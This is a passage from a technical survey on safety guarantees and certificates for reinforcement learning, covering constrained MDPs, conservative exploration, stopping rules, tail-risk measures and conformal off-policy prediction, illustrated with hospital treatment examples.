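Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) extended the uniform-PAC criterion to constrained MDPs in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. They count the episodes with an optimality gap above ε and, separately, the episodes whose expected cost exceeds the limit by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, both counts must stay below F(ε) for all ε at once. Low cost in one episode does not offset excess cost in another. When the bounds hold, any positive optimality gap and any excess cost both shrink to zero.

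UOpt-RPGPD still uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise harm, but stops it from swinging by adding two terms to the objective, both scaled by τ. One rewards the policy for choosing at random, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero. In the two-drug example with τ = 0.1, the best policy gives the strong drug to 88% of patients when the multiplier is 1.4, to 50% at 1.5 and to 12% at 1.6. Because the policy changes gradually with the multiplier, the two can settle together.

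However, they settle at the wrong point, because the pull on λ makes the expected cost exceed the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.1, λ settles at about 1.485 and 57% of patients get the strong drug, which gives an expected cost of 1.15.

UOpt-RPGPD therefore reduces τ as k^(−1/7), where k is the episode number, and reduces its learning rate faster, as k^(−11/14). For the millionth patient, τ is still about 0.14, and the policy that the algorithm is moving towards exceeds the limit by about 0.2. Halving that excess takes about 128 times as many patients. The algorithm also uses an exploration bonus like UBEV's.

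With one cost, the limit on each count is of order

S^3.5·A²·H²⁵ / (ξ⁷ε⁷),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ξ is the slack, the amount by which the expected cost of some policy stays below the limit. The program must know the slack, but not a policy that achieves it. In the ten-day problem with 20 states and 4 treatments, with a slack of 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ episodes.

The corresponding bound on strong regret grows as K^(6/7), compared with K^0.93 for the algorithm of Müller and colleagues. Methods that solve for the whole policy by linear programming achieve √K growth. Kitamura and colleagues do not know whether their higher rate comes from their proof or is unavoidable for uniform-PAC primal-dual algorithms.

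In a test on a random problem with 30 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, where every gain in reward reduced the second reward by the same amount, UOpt-RPGPD converged to the best policy. Without the two stabilising terms it did not converge, with the usual bonus it learned slowly, and with fixed rates it settled on a biased policy. These results support the explanation of the swings, but they do not test the bound, because all algorithms ran with their bonuses cut by a factor of a thousand, and τ and the learning rate shrank at different rates from those above. For the rates in the experiment, the theorem's bound grows as about 1/ε⁶⁷.

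The count does not limit when violations occur, and Kitamura and colleagues state that their algorithm may break the constraints while it explores.

### A promise about the final policy

A hospital that plans to stop learning and keep one policy may care mainly about that policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, from September 2026, gives a guarantee for it in problems too large for a table. The paper assumes either known features that describe transitions, rewards and costs exactly, as in FLUTE's setting, or a more general function class with bounded eluder dimension. Some policy must satisfy the constraints with slack, but the learner need not know which.

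The method uses the same two stabilising terms. It estimates values directly from past episodes, with a bonus for unfamiliar cases, and does not build a model of the transitions. It describes the policy with a short list of weights, which it refits after each episode so that the differences between actions match the ideal update on a small fixed set of cases.

Unlike UOpt-RPGPD, it keeps τ fixed at a value proportional to the target accuracy ε, so the remaining bias is also of order ε. It also keeps the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier fixed, whereas the analysis by Müller and colleagues needed a limit that grew as 1/ε and a τ that shrank as ε². This is the main reason that the number of episodes falls from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶ when each update reuses all past data. With only fresh data in each update, the number is of order 1/ε¹⁰. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate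 Convergence for Online CMDPs* also reaches order 1/ε⁶, for tabular problems, by tightening the limit on harm during learning. Any method needs at least order 1/ε² episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the last of K policies has an optimality gap and an excess cost that are both at most of order ε, plus an error that depends on how well the weights can represent the ideal policy. The final policy may therefore exceed the limit slightly, and a hospital that can't accept this would have to train against a stricter limit. The theorem doesn't bound the K − 1 earlier policies, whereas the uniform last-iterate guarantee covers every episode. For the ten-day problem, with one feature for each of the 80 combinations of state and treatment, K is about 5 × 10²¹ when ε is close to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

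In a small simulated problem with four steps, the stabilising terms made the learner much steadier. Late in training, the excess cost without the terms varied within a run over a range of about 0.22 with fresh data and 0.18 with reused data (medians over 30 runs). With the terms, the ranges were 0.003 and 0.007. These ranges measure steadiness and not safety, because a policy that stayed just outside the limit would have an equally small range.

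### Staying within the limit in every episode

At the start, the program has no data on the side effects of an untested policy, so it can't guarantee the first patient's safety unless it is given a policy already known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the hospital knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and also knows that cost, though the paper shows how to relax the requirement of knowing the cost.

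Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Before each episode it computes, for every policy, a cost estimate that is deliberately too high. It considers only policies whose estimate is within the limit and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. In a successful run the true cost is never above the estimate, so

P(C(π_k) ≤ limit for every episode k up to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

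The high estimate is in effect a certificate for harm, since it gives an upper bound on expected cost before the episode. Here the algorithm responds to a bad certificate by rejecting the policy, whereas ORLC leaves the response to people.

At first there is too little data for even the known safe policy to pass the test. OptPess-LP plays that policy anyway until its estimated cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. Policies close to the safe one then pass too, so the learner can begin to move away from it.

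This first phase can be very long. In the ten-day problem, suppose the known safe policy always gives the mild drug, so its cost is 0, and the limit is 1. With δ = 0.05 and a planned run of a billion patients, the published formula adds 201·√(36/n) to the cost of each day, where n is the number of visits to that state and action on that day. The ten additions must total less than 0.5. Even if all patients were in the same state on any given day, this would take about 585 million patients, or 1,600 years at 1,000 a day. Each of these patients would get 5 symptom-free days instead of 6.5. Halving the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit would make the phase about four times as long.

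Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give an algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for the case where the hospital knows that a safe policy exists and how much harm it causes, but not the policy itself. The algorithm starts with a stricter limit than the real one and gradually relaxes it. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. But episodes under the limit offset episodes over it in this total, and according to the paper, the algorithm does break the limit in the initial episodes.

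OptPess-LP solves a linear program with a variable for every combination of state, action and step, which is impossible with billions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with OPSE-LCMDP, an algorithm for linear decision processes. OPSE-LCMDP again puts a penalty weight on cost, but sets the weight before each episode instead of adjusting it afterwards.

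The algorithm first computes a pessimistic estimate of the harm from the policy for the highest allowed penalty weight. If even that estimate is above the limit, it plays the known safe policy. Otherwise it tries a weight of zero and plays the resulting policy if its pessimistic estimate is within the limit. If it is not, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range between the two weights to find the lowest one that meets the limit. Testing an unsuitable weight takes computing time, but no patient receives the resulting policy.

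With d features, the algorithm plays the known safe policy in at most order d³H⁴/ξ² episodes, times a logarithm of K. For d = 20 features, H = 10 steps and a slack of ξ = 1, that bound is 80 million episodes before constants and logarithms. The algorithm's regret is of order H⁴·√(d⁵K)/ξ. In simulations the algorithm never broke the limit, while an earlier algorithm for linear problems did. The theory allows only one measure of harm. It also requires every episode to start in the same state, so it does not cover a hospital whose patients differ on arrival.

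| Method | What its cost guarantee covers | What it needs to know about safety at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | The sum of all violations, without cancellation | That some policy has slack |
| UOpt-RPGPD | The number of episodes over the limit by more than ε, for every ε | The slack |
| *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* | The final policy, to within order ε | The slack |
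| OptPess-PrimalDual | The signed total, so only an average | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves |
| OptPess-LP | Every single episode | A safe policy and its cost |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Every single episode | A safe policy and its slack |

The last two guarantees limit each policy's expected cost, so an individual patient may still bleed for many days. Like the guarantees for reward, they hold only while the transition probabilities stay fixed.

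## Acting on a certificate: stop, hand over or fall back

People decide how to respond to ORLC's certificates. A hospital could stop the program once its certificate is small. The hospital could also have a doctor take over whenever the certificate is large, or fall back on a treatment it already trusts. The choice affects later patients too, because each patient's treatment determines what the program learns next.

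### Stopping when the certificate is small

In best-policy identification, a learner explores for as long as it needs and then outputs one policy. Rewards earned while exploring don't count towards its score. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm of this type called BPI-UCBVI. It explores optimistically, like UCBVI, but before each episode it also computes an upper bound on the gap of the policy it is about to play. When the bound is at most ε, it stops and outputs that policy.

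The ceiling comes from a backward pass over the actions that the policy takes:

G_h(s, a) = min{H, 6√(Var·β★/n) + 36H²β/n + (1 + 3/H) · (average G_{h+1} of the next state)}.

Here n is the number of visits to the state and action at step h, and Var is the variance of the next state's optimistic value. Both β★ and β grow like ln n, but β has an extra factor of S. As in ORLC, this factor appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, G at the start of the episode is at least the true gap in every episode. The learner can therefore check this bound after each episode and stop whenever it is small enough.

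Without an upper bound on each policy's gap, a designer could run a low-regret algorithm and pick one of its past policies at random. The average gap would be small, but the pick might be one of the bad policies. According to Ménard and colleagues, limiting the probability of a bad pick to δ adds a factor of 1/δ² to the number of episodes needed, which is 400 at δ = 0.05.

BPI-UCBVI needs at most on the order of SAH³·ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes, ignoring further logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. The theorem covers only ε up to 1/S², and its constant exceeds 10¹⁵. The stopping rule is also slow. Take the ten-day treatment problem with 20 states, 4 treatments and δ = 0.05. Even in the most favourable case, where every patient passes through the same states, G can't fall to 5 symptom-free days before about 12 million patients, or 33 years at 1,000 a day. Until the program stops,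 there is no guarantee of how well it treats patients.

A hospital may not need a policy close to the best one. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, study a learner that must find a policy whose return is above a threshold, such as the known result of standard care, or report that none exists. A rule that accepts any policy within ε of the best doesn't fit this task, because the best return is unknown and so nobody can tell which ε would guarantee the threshold.

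Their algorithm adapts BPI-UCRL, the algorithm from *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) that stops when the upper and lower ends of its interval are within ε of each other. The new version instead compares each end with the threshold. If the lower end for the current policy is above the threshold by a small margin, that policy becomes a candidate. If the upper end for the best policy is below the threshold, the learner concludes that no policy is good enough.

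The search runs in phases, with an allowed error rate of 1/3 in the first phase that falls by a factor of three in each later one. Because this rate is high at first, the algorithm tests each candidate policy on new episodes and accepts it only if its average reward, minus a confidence margin, reaches the threshold. It reports that no policy qualifies only in a phase whose error rate is below δ/10, which is the fifth phase or later for δ = 0.05.

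The test needs relatively few episodes because it evaluates a single policy on data that had no part in choosing it. In the ten-day problem, a candidate from the first phase that beats the threshold by one symptom-free day should pass after about 1,000 patients, regardless of the number of states. The search needs far more patients, with a limit of about 6 million in the first phase alone. If the best return equals the threshold, the expected number of episodes is infinite for any algorithm with this guarantee.

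Certificates can also direct exploration without ending it. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that needs a good policy for each of several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for efficiency. After each phase, the learner compares an optimistic and a conservative estimate for each function and practises more on those where the two are far apart. With H = 10, if the estimates differ by 5 for one function and 0 for another, the odds of practising on the first rather than the second rise by a factor of 1.65. Eight of every nine episodes collect the fresh data that the conservative estimates need. The number of phases is fixed, so a small certificate never ends the run early.

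### A gate before deployment

Steier proposes a gate with two checks. Before trying to improve a policy from past records, the designer checks whether the records contain enough evidence about the policy. Before deploying the policy, the designer checks that its certificate is below a tolerance. After deployment, the designer keeps tracking the certificate and halts the program if it rises above the tolerance, since this may mean conditions have changed.

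The first check is needed because the records come from other policies. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done by giving more weight to past cases where the action taken matches the new policy's choice. Suppose doctors gave a new drug to a random 10% of 1,000 patients. To estimate the result of giving it to everyone, one common method counts each recovery on the new drug ten times and averages over all 1,000 patients. The weighted results range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±0.43. A plain average over the 100 patients on the new drug would give ±0.14.

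The longer the episode, the fewer past records match the policy being tested. If doctors chose between two treatments by coin toss on each of ten days, a policy that fixes each day's treatment in advance matches about 1 record in 1,024. Testing on past records can protect patients from the start, because nobody has to receive the policy during the test, but it cannot justify approving a drug that the doctors never gave.

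Steier illustrates the gate with a grid of 100 squares and 30 steps per episode. A policy trained on 5,000 episodes of random moves fails the first check because, after weighting, the records are equivalent to 74 episodes at the worst step, and the check requires 200. After 200 more episodes that follow the new policy with some random moves, the figure is 312, and the policy passes. Its certificate is 0.12 of the largest possible return, below the tolerance of 0.15, so the designer deploys it.

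The 0.12 is probably optimistic, and Steier doesn't state which formula produced it. If there are four moves and the 156,000 observed steps are spread evenly, each combination of square and move has 390 visits. ORLC's simplest margin at δ = 0.1 is then about 0.16 of the largest return for the first step, before adding the margins for the other 29. In the example, the policy passes only because someone allowed 200 exploratory episodes before it had a certificate.

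### How a veto can freeze the learner

Suppose a doctor takes over and prescribes the old drug whenever the program's certificate is above 0.2. In the two-drug example, the old drug has cured 70% of its patients and the new drug's interval still runs from 0.07 to 0.93, so the program proposes the new drug with a certificate of 0.86. The doctor overrules it and prescribes the old drug.

That patient's result narrows the old drug's already narrow interval and adds nothing about the new one. The program therefore makes the same proposal with the same certificate for every later patient, and the doctor overrules it each time. Switching to the old drug wouldn't help, because its certificate has to allow for the new drug being as good as 0.93. Even after a million patients on the old drug, that certificate would be about 0.23. No policy's certificate can ever get below the doctor's limit.

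If the new drug cures 80% of patients, each patient after the veto loses 0.1 expected cures, or 100,000 per million patients. About 175 more patients on the new drug would have brought its certificate down to 0.2. If the new drug cures only 50%, the program would have abandoned it after 22 patients, losing 4.4 expected cures. The veto prevents that loss, but if the new drug cures 80%, the loss from the veto exceeds 4.4 expected cures after 44 patients.

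ORLC's guarantee doesn't cover this situation, because its proof assumes that the learner plays the policies it certifies. Each episode with a large certificate should add visits to combinations with little data, which limits the number of large certificates. Under the veto, the visits go to other combinations, so the number of large certificates has no limit.

A uniform-PAC learner can also settle permanently on the wrong drug, but with probability at most δ. With the veto, this is certain whenever the better drug starts with too little data, unless the doctors who take over prescribe different drugs from one another. Their patients then provide the missing data, and the program can learn from them.

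### Falling back on a known treatment

Conservative exploration also relies on a trusted treatment, but it lets the learner depart from it now and then. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a baseline policy whose return ρ_b is already known, for example from years of records. They require that, with high probability, after every episode k,

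ρ(π₁) + ρ(π₂) + … + ρ(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · ρ_b.

With α = 0.05, the total expected return of the policies played so far must be at least 95% of the baseline's over the same episodes. The condition uses expected returns because even the best policy could fall short on realised rewards through bad luck.

Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy and a lower bound on its return. It adds this bound to the bounds for the policies it has already played. It plays the optimistic policy if the total meets the condition and the baseline otherwise. Every baseline episode earns more than the condition requires, so the surplus grows until the learner can play an optimistic policy and still meet the condition.

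In the two-drug example, each patient on the old drug adds 0.035 to the surplus. The first patient on the new drug counts as 0.07 cures, the lower bound, against a required 0.665. That uses 0.595 of the surplus, which 17 patients on the old drug cover. Later patients on the new drug use less because the lower bound rises with the data. The veto doesn't keep a surplus, so even a thousand good results on the old drug never lead to a trial of the new one.

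The condition limits only the total. After 10,000 patients on the old drug, it would allow a policy that cures nobody for the next 526. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires every policy to have a return of at least γ, a floor somewhat below the baseline's return. Its algorithm, StepMix, considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to the optimistic policy. It finds the earliest switch for which the lower bound on the return is above the floor, then mixes in the policy that switches one step earlier until the mixture's lower bound equals the floor.

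With one decision per patient, this means choosing a drug at random. If the floor is 0.65, the program can give the new drug to 8% of patients at first, since 92% of 0.70 plus 8% of 0.07 is about 0.65. This share rises as the new drug's lower bound rises. As with other randomised policies, the floor holds only on average over the random choice.

The table compares the rules when the new drug's true cure rate is 80% and the results from the eleventh patient on match that rate. It uses the simple intervals from the example and counts only new patients.

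| Rule | Protection for patients | Patients kept on the old drug before everyone can get the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Play every proposal, stop at a certificate of 0.2 | None until it stops | 0 |
| Doctor gives the old drug if the certificate is above 0.2 | Old drug's recovery rate | All, forever |
| Conservative exploration, α = 0.05 | 95% of the old drug's total | About 400 |
| Conservative exploration, α = 0.01 | 99% of the old drug's total | About 2,700 |
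| Random mixture, floor of 0.65 | At least 0.65 for each policy, on average | About 250 |
| Random mixture, floor of 0.675 | At least 0.675 for each policy, on average | About 630 |

The stopping rule avoids the freeze because nobody interferes with exploration, but the early patients bear the risk. A certificate gate on its own freezes unless the learner can collect exploratory data elsewhere, such as in a separate trial. Conservative exploration avoids the freeze, but it causes a delay and a small loss that the hospital accepts in advance. It also needs a baseline better than the required minimum. If the hospital tolerates no loss, the baseline has no surplus over that minimum and the learner can freeze again.

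For episodic problems, Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. They assume that every reward is at least some positive amount, which is false in the ten-day problem, where a day with symptoms earns nothing. StepMix's caution adds a term to its regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes K, apart from logarithms. That term increases as the floor approaches the baseline's return, and its main part is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the distance between them.

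Simulations support these results on small problems. Garcelon and colleagues tested a continuing version of their method on a small warehouse inventory problem, averaging over 100 runs. It never broke its condition, while UCRL2, the ordinary optimistic learner, often did in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. In tests, StepMix never went below its floor and converged to the best policy. On a problem with 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, OptPess-LP played the baseline for the entire run, so its regret grew linearly, although its regret bound grows only as √K. A safety test can thus keep a learner from exploring in practice even when its regret bound implies that it will eventually explore.

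Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, combine this approach with off-policy tests. Their learner checks the conservative condition by reweighting data from its own earlier episodes, without a model of the transitions. They prove that, with high probability, the learner never violates the condition. They also extend the method to neural networks and test that version empirically.

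### What a deployed learner's monitors watched

Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, is an example of monitoring in a real trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people took part between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm used data from a toothbrush with sensors to decide whether to send a prompt. It used a form of Thompson sampling and updated one shared model every Sunday with everyone's data. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants.

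*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard in which staff checked each day how many prompts every participant had received. They contacted the software team if the number was above an upper limit or below a lower one. Too many prompts could annoy people into ignoring them or dropping out, and too few would give no benefit.

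Other safeguards ran automatically. Each morning the system prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could follow the last schedule it had received. If the system failed to build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability ½. It stored malformed data but kept them out of the weekly updates.

These checks detect software faults and unusual numbers of prompts, but they aren't certificates because they don't bound how much worse the current policy is than the best one. A policy that sent a normal number of prompts at useless times would pass all of them. According to the monitoring paper, an online algorithm can be validated only after the trial, for example by off-policy analysis.

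Oralytics also had little need for a veto, because an unnecessary prompt does little harm. Its fallback was a coin toss, which keeps providing data on both actions, and the team kept the policy random so that learning could continue. A hospital can't handle a dangerous drug this way. The monitoring paper notes that, in trials where actions may have side effects, the patient's current state restricts which actions the algorithm may choose.

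A certificate might have been informative at this scale. The 72 participants with usable data account for about 10,000 decisions. If half were prompts, a simple interval for the average reward after a prompt would be about ±2% of the reward's range. But that interval assumes independent decisions, and decisions about the same person aren't independent. An average over everyone also wouldn't show whether a prompt helps a particular person at a particular time.

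## When a good average hides a rare disaster

The certificates so far bound an average over all possible outcomes of an episode. Suppose the ten-day treatment program can use one of two policies. Policy A gives every patient 9 symptom-free days, while policy B gives 90% of patients 10 symptom-free days and the rest none. Both have an average return of 9, so a certificate of 8.9 to 9.1 would be valid for either. If no policy has a higher return, both also have an optimality gap of zero. ORLC's interval for B may narrow more slowly because B's results vary more, but it also narrows to 9.

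Dann and colleagues chose to certify the average return for two reasons. They argued that chance generally prevents a learner from accurately predicting the reward it will actually receive, and that most learners maximise the average. They left certificates for other features of the reward distribution to future work, giving conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an example. CVaR is the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. For the worst tenth, CVaR is 9 for policy A and 0 for policy B.

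### The worst tenth of episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this difference in simulated robots that learn to navigate around hazards. Each safety violation adds to an episode's cost, and the budget is 25 per episode. They took policies trained by five standard algorithms that limit the average cost, ran each policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the costs of the ten costliest.

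On one task, the algorithm CPO had an average cost of 19, which is within the budget. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. Across all algorithms and tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, although the highest figure comes from a single training run.

Stricter training did not help on the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including one that raised the penalty on cost whenever the worst recent episodes went over budget. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two tasks where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works only where a policy can reliably produce episodes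 that are both safe and rewarding. A certificate for the worst tenth would have revealed the problem on the navigation tasks without supplying a better policy.

### A certificate for a risk-averse goal

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, developed a certificate for a goal that penalises bad outcomes more heavily than the average does. The entropic risk of a policy is

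−(1/b) · ln E[e^(−b·R)],

where R is the realised reward and b > 0 sets the strength of risk aversion. (Papers differ on the sign of this parameter, so b here is its size.) The result is the guaranteed reward that a risk-averse person would consider as good as the uncertain one. When b is close to zero it equals the ordinary return. Policy A scores 9 at every b, while policy B scores 8.4 at b = 0.1 and 2.3 at b = 1.

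Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, works like BPI-UCBVI, which explores until an upper bound on its own policy's gap is small enough. Entropic-BPI calculates with e^(−b·R) instead of R. On this scale, rewards from successive steps multiply instead of adding, so a backward pass from the last step still works. The pass produces a width that bounds how far the policy is from the best one on the exponential scale.

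The same width can correspond to very different entropic gaps, because the gap depends on the ratio between two values on the exponential scale. The learner therefore stops when the width is at most 1 − e^(−bε) times its optimistic estimate of the best value. Suppose b = 1, ε = 0.1 and the best policy always earns 10. Its value on the exponential scale is e^(−10), or 0.000045, so the width must fall below 0.0000043 before the learner stops. Essakine and Vernade also analyse a version that never stops, in which the same width controls the entropic gap in every episode.

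This precision requires many episodes. Suppose a policy earns 10 for every patient except one in 22,000, for whom it earns 0. At b = 1, that patient adds as much to the average of e^(−R) as all the others together, so the policy scores 9.3 instead of 10. To distinguish this policy from one that always earns 10, a learner has to see an event that happens once in 22,000 episodes. The proof of the lower bound uses problems of this kind, where failures have a probability of about e^(−bH).

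For small ε, the lower bound and the Entropic-BPI bound both equal, up to constants and logarithms, the usual SAH³/ε² times a factor that depends on b·G, where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. The table shows the factor for G = 10.

| Risk aversion b | Entropic risk of policy B (policy A scores 9) | Factor on the number of episodes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 1.1 |
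| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 220 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 million |

With 20 states, 4 treatments and ε = 0.1, the usual formula gives 8 million patients, and at b = 1 the factor raises this to about 1.8 billion. The factor depends on the reward, not directly on the episode's length. If the only reward is 1 for recovery on the last day, G is 1 and the factor at b = 1 is about 1.1.

The exponential cost remains even without learning by trial and error. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can query a simulator about any state and action, in a continuing problem where later rewards count for less. For an effective horizon of 10 steps and b = 1, their analysis cuts the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000, and an existing lower bound rules out a smaller exponent. *Provably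 Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves that exponential dependence on the horizon is also unavoidable in the worst case when the learner has only past records.

CVaR is easier to learn. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) measures regret by the CVaR of the worst fraction τ of episodes. Under a continuity assumption, its bound grows as 1/√τ, so focusing on the worst tenth raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2. Without that assumption, the factor is 10. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, including Dann and Brunskill, proposed an earlier algorithm for this goal in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019). It explores by shifting probability from the worst outcomes to the best ones in its estimates. The paper's theory covers long-run convergence when evaluating a policy,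 so it gives no bound for the next episode.

Tail measures can also apply to whole runs of a learner instead of single patients. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average regret in the worst fraction of runs, and the bound grows only logarithmically as that fraction shrinks. This bound doesn't protect against policy B, because if 9 is the best possible average return, a learner that gives B to every patient has zero regret in every run.

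### A certificate for a trained neural network

None of these bounds covers large neural networks. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by certifying a policy only after training has ended. They trained simulated robots on five movement tasks for 300,000 steps with the REDQ algorithm, then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes. They used these episodes to train a second network to predict the reward that would follow from a given state. The certificate is an upper bound on that network's average squared prediction error, and they tested it on another 100 episodes.

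The bound on the true error comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to predictors whose weights are partly random. The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior, and fits a new distribution to the data. The bound depends on the error on the data plus a penalty for how far the new distribution is from the prior. A prior chosen without data is usually poor, so the penalty is large.

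Tasdighi and colleagues therefore split the 100 episodes into groups of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50. The predictor fitted to one group serves as the prior for the next. At each later stage, they bound how much the new predictor's error exceeds half of the previous one's, then add half of the previous bound. After five such steps, the loose bound from the first group contributes only 1/32 of its value to the final bound.

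The table gives the ranges for five fully trained policies per task, with errors scaled by the largest return seen in training.

| Task | Certified ceiling on the error | Error in the test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.068–0.078 | 0.038–0.044 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.040–0.078 | 0.021–0.047 |
| Hopper | 0.069–0.139 | 0.041–0.061 |
| Humanoid | 0.163–0.288 | 0.067–0.107 |
| Walker2d | 0.054–0.127 | 0.035–0.072 |

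The ceiling was above the test error for all 25 policies, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It was much looser for some policies from early in training. In one Hopper run, the ceiling was 2.85 and the error was 0.155. Tasdighi and colleagues report that more stages generally gave tighter bounds, but in their full results a simpler single-split version had the lower ceiling for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies.

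This certificate can distinguish policy A from policy B. Always predicting 9 gives no error on A. On B, the prediction is off by 1 for nine patients in ten and by 9 for the tenth, so the average squared error is 9. By Markov's inequality, this means the reward is at least 6 away from the prediction in at most a quarter of episodes. The certificate doesn't directly give a lower bound on the reward, though, and a policy that reliably does badly can also have a low prediction error.

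The stated total error probability of 3.5% should be treated as approximate, because the theory assumes independent data, but states from the same episode share most of their future rewards. Keeping only every third or fifth state reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. The prediction also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value.

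The certificate applies only to the frozen policy, not to the episodes played during training, and any further learning would require a new certificate. Tasdighi and colleagues tested one learning algorithm in one physics simulator, and leave trials on real robots and certificates during training to future work.

The number of test episodes also limits what we can learn about rare disasters. If a fixed policy runs for 100 independent episodes without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that its disaster rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a disaster.

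### An interval for the next patient's reward

A prediction interval covers the reward of a single episode. The usual method, conformal prediction, relies on ranking past rewards. Suppose 99 patients have been treated under a fixed policy. If the next patient comes from the same population, that patient's reward is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest earlier reward is at most 5%. This lower limit is 9 under policy A and almost certainly 0 under policy B, because about ten of the 99 patients would get nothing under B.

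More data do not narrow such an interval to a point. After 10,000 patients on policy B, Hoeffding's inequality puts the expected return within ±0.14 of the observed average, but a 95% interval for the next patient's return still runs from 0 to 10. The interval can also leave out any disaster rarer than its error rate, so at the 80% level the interval for policy B could be the single value 10.

Testing a new policy this way usually relies on records from an old one. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) weights each past episode by how much more likely its total reward is under the new policy. Suppose doctors gave policy B to a random 10% of patients and policy A to the rest. Only 1% of all patients got a reward of 0, so an unweighted 95% floor would be 9. Under policy B, rewards of 0 and 10 are each ten times as likely as in the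 records, and a reward of 9 never occurs. With these weights, the floor drops to 0.

If the weights are exact, the interval covers the next episode's reward with at least the stated probability, however few records there are. If the weights are estimated, coverage can fall by up to half their average error, so an average error of 0.1 could lower 95% coverage to 90%. The old policy must also have been able to produce every result the new one can.

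For a single decision, *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects past cases so that their treatments match the new policy's choices. The resulting prediction intervals contain the outcome at exactly the promised rate if the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment are known, as in a randomised trial. Otherwise, this guarantee holds only in the limit of many records. The paper extends the method to several decisions, but long episodes remain hard, as they do for other methods that test a policy on past records. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using the first few observed rewards and filling in the rest from a learned model, though its guarantee also holds only in the limit of many records. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) bounds the whole distribution of rewards, including its CVaR,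 with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of records.

All four methods take the policy as given, but ORLC chooses each policy from its own data, so it could not simply attach one of these intervals to the policy it chose. Their coverage is also averaged over patients. If 5% of patients are over 80, a 95% interval could be wrong for all of them and still have 95% coverage overall.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

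Every bound in this literature, including those for the worst tenth, is computed from the rewards or costs that the designer chose to record. Suppose a strong drug gives patients 9 symptom-free days on average and a mild drug gives 8. The strong drug also damages the kidneys of 2 patients in 100, but the program records only symptoms.

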